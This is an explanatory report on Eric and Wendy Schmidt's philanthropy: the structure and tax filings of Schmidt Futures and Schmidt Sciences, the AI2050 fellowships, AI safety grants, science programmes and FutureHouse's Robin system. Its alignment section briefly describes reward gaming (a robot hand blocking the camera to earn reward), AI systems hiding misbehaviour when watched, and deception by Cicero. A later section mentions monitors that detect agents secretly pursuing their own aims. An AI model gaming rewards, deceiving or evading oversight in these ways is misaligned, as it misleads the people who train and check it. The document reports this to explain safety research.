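# Schmidt Futures: Eric Schmidt's philanthropy in AI science and policy

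## How Schmidt Futures was set up, and how it became Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Futures is a philanthropic initiative that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2017 to find talented people and pay for their work in science, technology and public policy. In 2024 the couple moved its core science work into a new non-profit, Schmidt Sciences, which now runs their programmes on artificial intelligence (AI).

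Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and former chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. He led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology, and chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) from 2018 to 2021. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board he used to chair, describes him as chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space. He became chair of the California Institute of Technology's board of trustees on 31 October 2026, according to Caltech's *Dr. Eric Schmidt Elected as Chair of the Board of Trustees* (2026).

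### Betting on people

Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022), a brochure for possible collaborators, says that the market for talent "is broken" and that many people with promising ideas never get a first backer. Hard problems also call for risks that governments and businesses cannot take alone. A private donor can lose money without answering to voters or shareholders, so under Schmidt Futures' method the donor backs an unproven person early. If the idea works, a government or company with far more money takes it up. AVPN, a network of social investors in Asia, has a one-sentence profile of Schmidt Futures that calls this "risk transfer".

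On this theory, the others who follow the donor's lead matter more than the first grant, because even a very rich family's giving is small beside the budget of a large public research agency. Schmidt Futures credited data-driven reforms by its fellows with more than 7,000 extra organ transplants a year. The figure is its own, and many people contribute to reforms of that kind, but the example illustrates the founders' hope that a modest grant to a few people would lead to changes that hospitals and regulators carry out at their own expense. This approach also gives the donor a standing reason to be close to government, and that closeness later drew most of the criticism.

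Schmidt Futures was also concerned with national competitiveness. According to the fact sheet, too many people at home had missed out on 20 years of progress, which reduced competitiveness and shrank the middle class. The International Strategy Forum, a fellowship focused on foreign policy, was meant to strengthen "progress and security" in a changing world order. Competitiveness became an explicit aim with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that Eric Schmidt launched in October 2021. *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, by the critical watchdog Tech Transparency Project, quotes SCSP's mission, which is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI reshapes security, the economy and society.

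### A foundation and a company

Before 2024, Schmidt Futures had a name and a staff but was not a separate legal entity. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and advocacy groups, describes it as an "initiative" of Futures Action Network LLC, a for-profit limited liability company, with money from organizations such as the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Schmidt Fund). The Schmidt Fund is a private foundation, a charity funded by one or a few donors. How much outsiders can learn about a grant depends on whether the company or the foundation paid for it.

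The foundation is the older body. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a database page built from tax returns, lists its filings back to 2013, when it took in $279 million. Gifts to it are tax-deductible, and in exchange it must pay tax on its investment income and spend a minimum amount on charitable purposes. In the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022), its public return for 2021, the tax was 1.39% of net investment income, or $1.28 million. The minimum was roughly 5% of its investment assets, or $61.2 million after adjustments, and the Schmidt Fund spent $62.5 million. Overheads count towards the minimum, so that spending included $24.5 million in operating and administrative costs of charitable work as well as $35.7 million in grants.

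Tax law also penalises a foundation for lobbying, backing candidates, owning too much of a business or, with narrow exceptions, doing deals with insiders. The Schmidt Fund had to answer a question on each. It also had to publish what it paid its officers and its biggest contractors. Most importantly, it had to list its grants, with the recipient, address, purpose and amount of each. The 2021 list ranges from $5 million for a schools emergency fund to $10,000 for individual fellows, who are listed by their initials.

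An LLC has none of those duties. Its owner can use it to give money to charities and buy shares in start-ups, keep any profit, and publish nothing about either, but money put into the company earns no charitable deduction. A foundation can also pay companies, but with more conditions. When the Schmidt Fund gave Entos Inc $1,130,500 for a chemical discovery platform in 2021, it had to make the payment for a charitable purpose, oversee how the company used the money, and put the payment on the public list.

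Schmidt Futures appears to have used this freedom. Teaserclub's *Schmidt Futures*, an investor database entry that is weak evidence taken alone, describes a mix of grants, investments and support for start-ups, and counts 14 transactions. Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions* is better evidence, and attributes the organization's past activities to both "charitable and non-charitable capital". The Tech Transparency Project calls Schmidt Futures a for-profit entity "designed to look like a charity". The legal form does not establish that, since many rich donors use LLCs for flexibility and never see a return, but it does prevent outsiders from checking.

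### Following the money

Grantees received money from the Schmidt Fund, whose grants are on public record, and from Futures Action Network LLC, whose own grants are not. In 2021 the Schmidt Fund took in $359 million in gifts, and the only managers it named as large contributors were Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It paid the LLC $11,036,128 that year as "grant advisor", several times what any other contractor got. The fee rose to $13,811,689 in 2022, according to Intellispect's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, which reproduces that year's return. The Schmidt Fund paid its grants directly to recipients, but applicants to two of its open programmes had to write to Schmidt Futures, which shared a Palo Alto address and a telephone number with the fund. In effect, Schmidt Futures advised on the grants and the foundation paid them.

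In 2021 the Schmidt Fund paid $3 million to the New Venture Fund, a charity in Washington, for the "America's Frontier Fund project". The Tech Transparency Project describes America's Frontier Fund as a non-profit venture fund that hopes to steer public money to defence-related technology start-ups. Its leader, Gilman Louie, sat on the NSCAI under Schmidt. The payment to the New Venture Fund itself is well documented, because the Schmidt Fund declared it under penalty of perjury. The declaration is dated 14 November 2022, which could have been nearly two years after the payment.

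The New Venture Fund hosts projects that have no charitable status of their own. The Schmidt Fund's entry for the $3 million grant does not show how the money was spent after it reached the host, whether on salaries, lawyers or something else.

Schmidt Futures' funding of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington non-profit that places fellows in federal agencies, is harder to trace. FAS listed Schmidt Futures first among its funders in its 2021 annual report, according to the Tech Transparency Project, but the Schmidt Fund listed no grant to FAS for that year, either paid or approved for later. The LLC is the most likely source. The money could also have come through another charity or in a different year, and the records that would settle the question are private.

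The Schmidt Fund ran some programmes itself instead of making grants to outsiders. In 2021 it spent $10.4 million on Rise, a scheme for gifted teenagers, $2.0 million on the SCSP and $1.0 million on Convergent Research, which launches small teams to build scientific tools. The heads of the SCSP and Convergent Research were on the fund's payroll. When Convergent Research later became a separate corporation, the fund gave it $8.2 million in cash and an interest in an LLC worth $964,687, according to GrantExec's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. So by 2022 the Schmidts had already run units that had their own names and chief executives but were legally part of the foundation, and they set up Schmidt Sciences in the same way.

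### The people in charge

Eric Braverman was chief executive of Schmidt Futures, according to Teaserclub. The tax returns are consistent with this. For 2021, the Schmidt Fund reported him as a full-time director paid $580,800, its highest salary. For 2022, it reported that he worked one hour a week without pay, so any salary he still drew came from an organization that does not file such returns. He left the board in August 2023, according to ProPublica's record of the filings.

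Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer, came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and worked on matters involving both research funding and government. He advised Convergent Research and took a close interest in how agencies hire outside experts. The foundation paid his 2018 salary of $283,250. Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist, ran the research side. He is a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery and a computer scientist best known for writing Make, a tool programmers have used for decades to build software.

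Kalil left to found Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and runs science and technology funds for other wealthy donors. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, lists 2024 as the founding year. Braverman was no longer on the board, so Feldman was the only one of the three to continue into the new structure.

### The 2024 change

The Schmidts announced Schmidt Sciences as a charitable organisation that had "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures over the previous five years, with Feldman as president and chief scientist. Its five focus areas were AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and a group of cross-science programmes now called Science Systems. Schmidt Sciences continues to run AI2050, a fellowship programme for AI researchers that began in 2022.

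Schmidt Sciences and Schmidt Futures are both legally part of the Schmidt Fund, although Schmidt Futures is sometimes given as the parent of Schmidt Sciences, an understandable mistake given their history. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* describes the organisation as Schmidt Sciences, LLC, a 501(c)(3) non-profit (the US tax category for charities) and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund. Schmidt Futures says that Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, another subsidiary of the fund, now operates it "charitably". The foundation's filing for 2024 supports this account, listing Feldman among its own key employees as president of Schmidt Sciences, with pay of $683,667.

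The change increased disclosure more than it altered control. Feldman is not on any of the Schmidt Fund's lists of key staff from 2018 to 2023, though he probably would have been if the foundation had been paying him a chief scientist's salary. His pay is public from 2024, as are grants that Schmidt Sciences makes with the foundation's money, but readers still have to wait for the tax return. Some awards made under Schmidt Sciences' name may be missing from that return, because its funding rules cover any money it "recommends from any source", which could include money from funders other than the Schmidt Fund. The foundation's 2024 filing lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt as its only directors and Eric Schmidt as its president.

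The foundation had in any case been growing before the new name arrived, as the figures from ProPublica show.

| Year | Gifts received ($m) | Charitable spending ($m) | Assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 448 |
| 2019 | 106.9 | 68.6 | 586 |
| 2020 | 335.3 | 50.1 | 1,056 |
| 2021 | 359.5 | 60.2 | 1,716 |
| 2022 | 23.3 | 160.4 | 1,118 |
| 2023 | 233.7 | 254.7 | 1,403 |
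| 2024 | 255.3 | 315.9 | 1,590 |

Charitable spending rose more than fivefold between 2021 and 2024, and the increase began two years before Schmidt Sciences opened. Some of the increase surely reflects more giving, but some may have come from the foundation taking over work that the LLC used to pay for. We can't tell how much without the LLC's accounts.

The Schmidt Sciences rule that most affects universities is its limit on indirect costs, the overheads, such as buildings and administration, that a research project shares with the rest of the institution. Schmidt Sciences pays none unless the award agreement expressly allows it. Even then, the overheads need advance approval and their own line in the budget, and they may not exceed 10% of the total award. The university covers the rest. The policy puts more of the Schmidts' money into research itself, and it favours institutions rich enough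 to absorb the difference. Schmidt Sciences also does not take unsolicited proposals. Researchers must answer an open call or wait for its staff to find them, which is close to Schmidt Futures' old practice of scouting for people.

Feldman still leads Schmidt Sciences. His staff profile, *Stuart Feldman*, lists him as president, responsible for fellowships, early-stage research projects and larger platforms. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* marks the end of the organisation's second year, with milestones including a new observatory system and a programme on trustworthy AI.

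Schmidt Futures still exists, but with a narrower role. It says it supports projects "at the intersection of talent and technology" that address specific, finite problems and connect to other parts of the Schmidts' philanthropy. It is probably small, since none of the foundation's key employees had a Schmidt Futures title in 2024, while some had titles at Schmidt Sciences and the SCSP.

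## AI2050 and the grants for AI safety research

AI2050 pays researchers, most of them at universities, to work on problems that its founders think people must solve for AI to benefit society. Schmidt Futures launched it in February 2022, when Eric and Wendy Schmidt promised $125 million over five years, and it moved to Schmidt Sciences in the 2024 reorganisation. The couple's grants specifically for AI safety began later, with a contribution to an industry fund in 2023, followed by a dedicated programme in 2025.

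### How AI2050 chooses its fellows

Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived AI2050 and co-chair it. Manyika was an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures at the time, and by 2024 he was a senior vice president at Google, according to Schmidt Sciences (2024). Moore and Halpern (2026) still named both men as co-chairs in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*. An executive at one of the largest AI developers has therefore helped lead a programme that funds outside research into the safety of such companies' products. Open publication gives some protection against that conflict of interest, and Schmidt Sciences describes the work AI2050 funds as open-source and published.

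AI2050 starts from a question: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" Fellows are supposed to assume this good outcome and work backwards to the problems people solved along the way. A funder worried mainly about catastrophe would more naturally start from the ways AI could go wrong.

Schmidt Sciences chooses AI2050 fellows from closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply. This spares academics from writing proposals that mostly fail, but it excludes researchers the nominators don't know. Senior fellows are chosen for their past contributions to the field, while early-career fellows hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts. The senior awards fit poorly with Schmidt Futures' idea of backing unproven people, since Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li were among the best-known AI researchers long before they became fellows.

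Early-career fellows in the first cohort could get up to $300,000 over two years, according to Schmidt Futures (2022). Senior awards are larger. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Gillian Hadfield named one of seven AI2050 senior fellows by Schmidt Futures* reports a total of up to $7 million for the seven senior fellows of 2023, an average of up to $1 million each.

### The ten hard problems

Fellows must work on at least one of ten "hard problems". Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, phrased them as things people will have solved by 2050:

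1. The scientific limits of current AI, such as weak causal reasoning, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks.
2. Failures of safety, security and reliability that cause harm or cost public trust.
3. Control of increasingly powerful AI, and its alignment with human aims.
4. The use of AI on humanity's greatest challenges, such as disease and climate change.
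5. Economic disruption, including the future of work and the position of countries that do not lead in AI.
6. Access to AI, and a say in its development, for people who now have neither.
7. Responsible research and deployment across different cultures and uses.
8. Misuse and competition among countries and companies, including autonomous weapons, races that sacrifice safety, and treaties whose terms each side can check.
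9. The adaptation of governments, schools and other institutions.
10. What it means to be human once people no longer need to strive for a living.

Manyika counts a problem as solved if people make enough progress to stay well ahead of it as AI advances. This standard is sensible for problems like security, where the work never ends, but it would make success hard to judge even in 2050.

AI2050's list of ten hard problems doesn't rank them or divide the money among them. Manyika put building AGI and controlling it under the same heading, "Capabilities", so a grant for either counts as progress. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on all ten and argues that extra effort on capabilities may achieve less than effort on the other nine, because an industry already works on capabilities. It adds that faster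 progress leaves society less time to prepare for stronger systems.

I find this argument persuasive for a donor of the Schmidts' size.

A $300,000 fellowship adds almost nothing to what companies spend on capabilities, but it can keep a small academic safety project going. The best counterargument is that academics sometimes pursue technical ideas that companies neglect.

Schmidt Futures promised at the launch to update the list "often", but on 31 August 2026 its page still gave the date of the last update as June 2023, more than three years earlier. The lack of updates has probably done little harm, because the examples were broad from the start. They already included self-improving systems and groups of interacting AI systems, which easily cover the 2026 fellows' projects on AI agents. But the list is so broad that almost any AI project fits it, so it can't do much to guide a funder's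 choices.

### Performance assurance and alignment

Two of the ten problems, performance assurance and alignment, cover most of what researchers call AI safety. Leech and colleagues separate them by the cause of the harm. Performance assurance deals with systems that fail at their task, and alignment deals with competent systems that pursue the wrong aim.

Assurance is about worst-case performance, whereas AI researchers usually report average or best results. A model that reads 99 scans in 100 correctly may still be unusable if nobody can tell which one it will get wrong. Part of the remedy is calibration. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right nine times in ten when it gives 90% confidence. Leech and colleagues found that modern systems were consistently overconfident, even on data like their training data. Accuracy also falls as inputs become less familiar.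 Some unfamiliar inputs are unavoidable because developers train systems on past data, so a safe system needs to detect them and stop or ask for help.

Developers can make a system more robust by adding noise and variety to its training data, or by "red-teaming", in which people or other AI systems look for inputs that make it fail. They can also study its internal workings to see which parts compute what. Formal verification offers the strongest assurance, a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification. But by the time of the review it had worked only on smaller models, and usually for narrow statements about inputs and outputs, which fall far short of showing that a system is harmless. The review covers research only up to January 2023, apart from a few later updates, so its assessments of particular methods are more dated than its definitions.

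Alignment research starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human judgements of the view from a fixed camera. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the same reward. Researchers can fix a flaw like this, but people care about too many things, in too many contexts, for anyone to list them all in advance. Leech and colleagues therefore suggest a more modest target, "intent alignment", in which a system at least tries to do what its user intends.

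Deception is harder to address because trainers reward behaviour that looks good and can penalise only the bad behaviour they detect. A system that can tell when people are watching would score just as well by hiding bad behaviour as by stopping it. Heavier penalties then increase the incentive to hide it, so a capable system's clean test record is weak evidence that it is safe. Whether ordinary training produces such systems is an empirical question, and Leech and colleagues had only rudimentary examples. They cite Cicero, a system that used deception and betrayal in the board game Diplomacy although its developers had trained it to be honest.

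### Five cohorts and the $125 million

AI2050 had 99 fellows after its fourth cohort, according to the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025). The fifth cohort, described in Kohlhaas's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2026), brought the total to 127. Schmidt Sciences (2024) did not announce the early-career half of the 2023 cohort until March 2024.

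| Cohort | Senior fellows | Early-career fellows | Announced awards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | Up to $4m (early-career only) | Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | Up to $12.5m | Schwartz Reisman Institute; Schmidt Sciences |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12m | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | More than $18m | Kempner Institute |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16m | Kohlhaas |

The commitment of $125 million over five years averages $25 million a year, but no cohort's announced awards have come close to that amount. The announced awards total about $62.5 million, half of the commitment. This excludes the first five senior fellows, whose award amounts were not in the launch release. If they received about as much as the 2023 senior fellows, the total would be nearer $67.5 million. Most of these figures are maximums, and the 2026 awards run for three years, well past the end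 of the commitment in early 2027.

This does not show that the Schmidts broke their promise. Fellows can get extra money for joint projects and computing, and the programme also pays for staff and annual meetings. The Schmidts may also count grants made under other names. But unless those other costs nearly equal the fellowships, the headline figure overstates what AI2050 has committed so far.

Tax records are little help in tracing AI2050's grants. Kindora's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, a fundraising database page, lists the Schmidt Fund's largest recent grants, down to $1.2 million, and none is listed under AI2050's name. Most fellowships would be too small to appear there.

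### What the fellows work on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the first senior fellows, proposed to work on probabilistic programming. A researcher using this method writes explicit assumptions about how uncertain events produce data, and the computer calculates the likely causes from the data. People can read the assumptions and may be able to prove properties of a system built from them, which is very hard to do with a neural network's billions of numerical weights. Russell's stated goals were better interpretability, provable safety and performance.

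Daniela Rus of MIT, another of the first five, studies liquid neural networks, which are smaller than standard networks and can keep learning after their initial training. She later founded a company, Liquid AI. The company is the clearest practical result among these projects, but the fellowship is only partly responsible for it, because Rus was already developing the networks when AI2050 chose her.

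Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, an early-career fellow in the 2023 cohort, co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Schmidt Sciences cited Transluce as an example of its fellows' impact. But a new organisation is an intermediate result, and its value depends mainly on whether its tools find dangerous behaviour that others miss.

Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, a senior fellow in 2024, wants to put an upper limit on the probability that a model does something harmful but very rare. Ordinary testing can't do this well. If a model has a probability *p* of misbehaving on each use, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Grosse is looking for methods that give a tighter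 limit than counting failures can.

Several 2026 projects respond to the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Francis Bach of the French institute Inria plans an external auditing layer to assess when the evidence supports an agent's action and when the agent should defer. Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon is studying how agents in teams could verify one another's commitments in ways that people can follow. Other fellows' projects have little to do with safety. Kelly Chibale works on drug discovery in Africa, and Sendhil Mullainathan wants to turn patterns detected by AI into testable scientific theories.

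### The safety science programme

Schmidt Sciences launched a separate programme for AI safety in February 2025. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models, with an average grant of about $370,000. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, offered computing power, and OpenAI offered access to its models.

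The recipients have widely different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned of catastrophic risks, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. The programme funds both, so it at least does not select for one view of the danger. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who works on the robustness of AI systems, was also on OpenAI's board. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they matter when researchers are supposed to scrutinise the companies.

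Individual grants vary widely in size. Ohio State's *Event Recap* reports that Schmidt Sciences gave $500,000 to Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin for AI safety research, and $92,364 to Sachin Kumar, who studies how to keep a language model safe at inference time, when it answers users after training. By July 2025 Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to the 27 projects, though five months is too short for most research to produce findings.

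That month Schmidt Sciences also joined the Alignment Project, a coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute that planned to direct up to $20 million to alignment research (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The announcement did not include Schmidt Sciences' share. The project has since made its first 60 awards, and the institute reported total support of £27 million after new partners joined.

The calls for proposals in 2026 were more ambitious. According to Schmidt Sciences, the Science of Trustworthy AI programme offered grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million, with decisions due in the summer. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for the call, says that frontier AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* lists three aims: to characterise and forecast misalignment,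 to develop measurements and remedies that generalise, and to oversee systems with superhuman abilities and groups of interacting agents. The work on misalignment is meant to explain why models still learn goals that fail in new conditions after safety training, which connects the assurance problem to the alignment problem.

Two narrower calls ran alongside it. A pilot programme offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a joint call with Google DeepMind, Google.org and others that offered up to $1 million per project for research on the risks from many agents interacting. Researchers could apply to all of these, which gives outsiders a route to safety funding that AI2050 does not.

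### The AI Safety Fund

The Schmidts' earliest gift specifically for AI safety research may have been to the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent tests of advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* listed Eric Schmidt as a donor, along with the four companies, two foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

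The Frontier Model Forum did not disclose in its announcements how much Eric Schmidt or Schmidt Sciences gave. By April 2024, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* named Schmidt Sciences in his place on an otherwise identical list of donors. Most likely, there was a single contribution, which the Forum later credited to the new organisation. There is no evidence that the eight donors gave equal shares, which would have been around $1.25 million each.

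The fund has since become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it until announcing in June 2025 that the institute was closing, and the Forum now manages the money directly, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. One recipient, Apollo Research, was funded to work on monitors that try to detect when an agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. The monitors do this without looking inside the model.

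### Comparison with Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the obvious funder to compare with the Schmidts. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Ohio State, an average of more than $330 million a year across all its causes. The Schmidt Fund's total expenses in 2024 were close to that average, at $313 million, according to ProPublica. But Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in the mid-2010s, about a decade before the Schmidts had a dedicated safety programme. Safety still competes for money with the Schmidts' other interests in AI. They recently gave FutureHouse $10 million for an "AI scientist", as much as the first 27 safety projects received together.

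The Schmidts have mostly backed academics, individually or in small teams. Open Philanthropy's grants also went to policy groups, training schemes and the running costs of non-profits, so they helped build organisations as well as fund research. The two sets of grantees overlap. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has received money from both Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund.

The two funders also differ in outlook. Open Philanthropy filed its AI grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". When Eric Schmidt announced the 2025 AI2050 fellows, he called AI "underhyped", especially for its potential to benefit humanity, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). AI2050 lists ten problems, and catastrophe is one item within one of them. The 2026 calls on misalignment, deception and superhuman systems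 have narrowed the difference, and a researcher could plausibly send much the same proposal to either funder.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants were easier to track than AI2050's. In June 2025 it had a public list of individual AI grants with recipients, purposes and, in most cases, amounts, such as $1,610,178 for the non-profit SeedAI. AI2050 names every fellow in its announcements but gives only a total for the cohort, so readers have to look in the Schmidt Fund's tax return for the payment to a particular researcher.

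## Paying for science and for young talent

The Schmidts have promised far more money to science and education than to AI safety. Schmidt Futures launched most of these programmes, and Schmidt Sciences has since taken over the scientific ones. Eric Schmidt himself was the main backer of FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI agents for biology.

### Bringing AI into other sciences

In October 2022 Schmidt Futures announced the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship, which pays young scientists to learn AI methods and use them in their own fields. The initiative totaled $148 million, according to the University of Chicago's *New Schmidt Futures Fellowship at UChicago*, and Chicago expected to fund more than 50 researchers from it over five years. Times of San Diego (2022) reported that nine universities would together support about 160 fellows a year. Toronto planned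 for ten fellows in the first year and 20 a year after that, on stipends of $100,000, according to Academica.

The fellowship is based on the idea that a biologist or astronomer who learns machine learning will use it better than a computer scientist who has to learn biology or astronomy. That seems plausible, since someone who knows the field can tell which questions matter and when a model's answer is nonsense. Schmidt Sciences now runs the fellowship at about the same size and also supports 20 faculty fellows a year. In its 2025 publications list, it credits the programme with work such as a July paper in *PLOS Computational Biology*. But postdocs at these universities would publish papers anyway. A better test would be whether the fellows' laboratories use AI more, or more productively, than those of applicants who just missed out.

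The gift to the Broad Institute was slightly larger and went to a single institution. In March 2021 the Schmidts gave $150 million to endow the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center, which works on machine learning and biology together. The Broad Institute called it Schmidt Futures' largest philanthropic gift to that date. An endowment is invested and the centre spends the returns, so a typical payout of 5% would provide about $7.5 million a year indefinitely. Eric Schmidt was on the institute's board when the gift was made.

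The money came from the Schwab Charitable Fund on Schmidt Futures' recommendation. Schwab manages donor-advised funds, in which donors take their tax deduction immediately, give up legal control of the money and suggest grants later. This is a third route for the Schmidts' giving, besides the Schmidt Fund and the LLC, so even a very large gift made this way might not appear among the Schmidt Fund's grants.

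Much of the centre's work is on causal inference, which tries to predict what happens when someone changes part of a system. A model may learn that two genes tend to be active together without learning whether switching one off would affect the other, which is what a drug developer needs to know. In April 2022 the centre's fellows developed AI methods for designing antibodies and for screening drugs virtually, according to the Broad Institute. Virtual screening predicts which compounds will bind to a target, so that a laboratory has to test only the most likely ones. The medical value of these methods depends on how many of their predictions are confirmed in laboratory tests. The centre is still hiring for fellowships that start from July 2027.

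Schmidt Sciences has since funded AI research outside the natural sciences too. In October 2026 it awarded $10 million for research on AI and the humanities, according to its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*.

### Focused research organisations

Some useful scientific projects are too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. In September 2020 Adam Marblestone, then a Schmidt Futures Innovation Fellow, and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organisation for such projects. It is a non-profit run like a start-up, with a chief executive and a full-time team who build one tool or dataset in a limited time. The staff don't have to win tenure or make a profit.

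Schmidt Futures launched Convergent Research in October 2021 to find suitable projects and set up an organisation for each (Schmidt Futures, 2021). According to MIT, Marblestone founded it with Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil. Its first two organisations were E11 Bio, which develops tools for mapping the brain's wiring, and Cultivarium, which makes little-studied microbes easier to engineer.

EvE Bio, which followed in 2023, shows why the model might be needed. A drug designed for one protein often acts on others, which can cause side effects or reveal a new use. EvE Bio set out to build the largest public dataset of interactions between drugs and human proteins. This requires thousands of routine measurements, which a doctoral student would struggle to build a career on and a drug company would have little reason to publish.

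Schmidt Futures (2023) and Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, jointly committed $50 million to Convergent. The money paid for EvE Bio and a second organisation, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which aims to measure proteins in single cells at a hundredth of the usual cost. Schmidt Futures did not say how much of the $50 million was its own.

Convergent has since raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders and launched almost a dozen organisations, according to Convergent Research's *About us*. That is very roughly $35 million per organisation. The funders include the Wellcome Trust, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Coefficient Giving, and in 2023 the British government promised up to £50 million for new research institutions of this type. This funding is probably the best evidence for Schmidt Futures' theory of risk transfer. It is weaker evidence that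 the model produces more science for the money, because that depends on how many researchers use the tools and datasets.

### FutureHouse and its AI scientist

Rodriques and Andrew White, a chemical engineer, founded FutureHouse in San Francisco in 2023. FutureHouse has described itself as "primarily funded by Eric Schmidt", and on another version of the same page it credits both Schmidts with making its first two years possible. Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation also gave money. FutureHouse was therefore never a Schmidt Futures programme, although people from that circle helped. Rodriques and White (2025) thank Kalil, Marblestone and Eric Schmidt in *Announcing Edison Scientific*.

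FutureHouse wanted to build an AI system that could form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. Its best-known attempt is Robin, which coordinates several AI agents. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how it looks for new uses for existing drugs:

1. A researcher enters the name of a disease. Robin draws up questions about it, and an agent called Crow searches the scientific literature for answers. Robin then lists ten mechanisms that might cause the disease.
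2. Crow writes a report on a possible laboratory test for each mechanism. A language model compares the reports two at a time, and Robin adopts the top-ranked test.
3. Robin proposes 30 drugs to try. A second search agent, Falcon, writes a longer report on each, and the language model ranks the drugs by the same method.
4. Human scientists choose from the top of the list and run the experiment.
5. A third agent, Finch, writes and runs code to analyse the data. Its choices vary from run to run, so Robin can launch ten separate analyses and look for a consensus. Robin then suggests a follow-up experiment or a new set of drugs.

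The language model judges 300 randomly chosen pairs of the 435 possible among thirty drugs. A statistical model then gives each drug a strength *s*, such that drug *i* beats drug *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), and ranks the drugs by strength. On average, 7.25 of the language model's top ten hypotheses were also in the human experts' top ten.

The first disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Cells at the back of the eye normally swallow the waste that light-sensing cells shed, but in patients they do this poorly. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make the cells swallow more. The researchers gave each drug to a standard line of human retinal cells, waited an hour and added beads that glow once a cell has taken them in. Three hours later, they measured the glow in each cell.

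A compound called Y-27632 worked in the first round, and Robin used that result to propose more drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, performed best of the ten that the team tested next. Finch's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold over untreated cells, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, apart from a correction for background light that made little difference, so the fourfold gap remains unexplained. Because both analyses found an increase, the evidence that ripasudil has an effect is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that effect. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the experiment can't show that ripasudil is the stronger drug.

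Robin connected findings that were already in print, which is useful if people had overlooked the connection. Other researchers had proposed drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease, and one paper in Robin's literature search had already reported that Y-27632 helps donated human cells swallow more. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the researchers behind Robin acknowledged that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in 2016.

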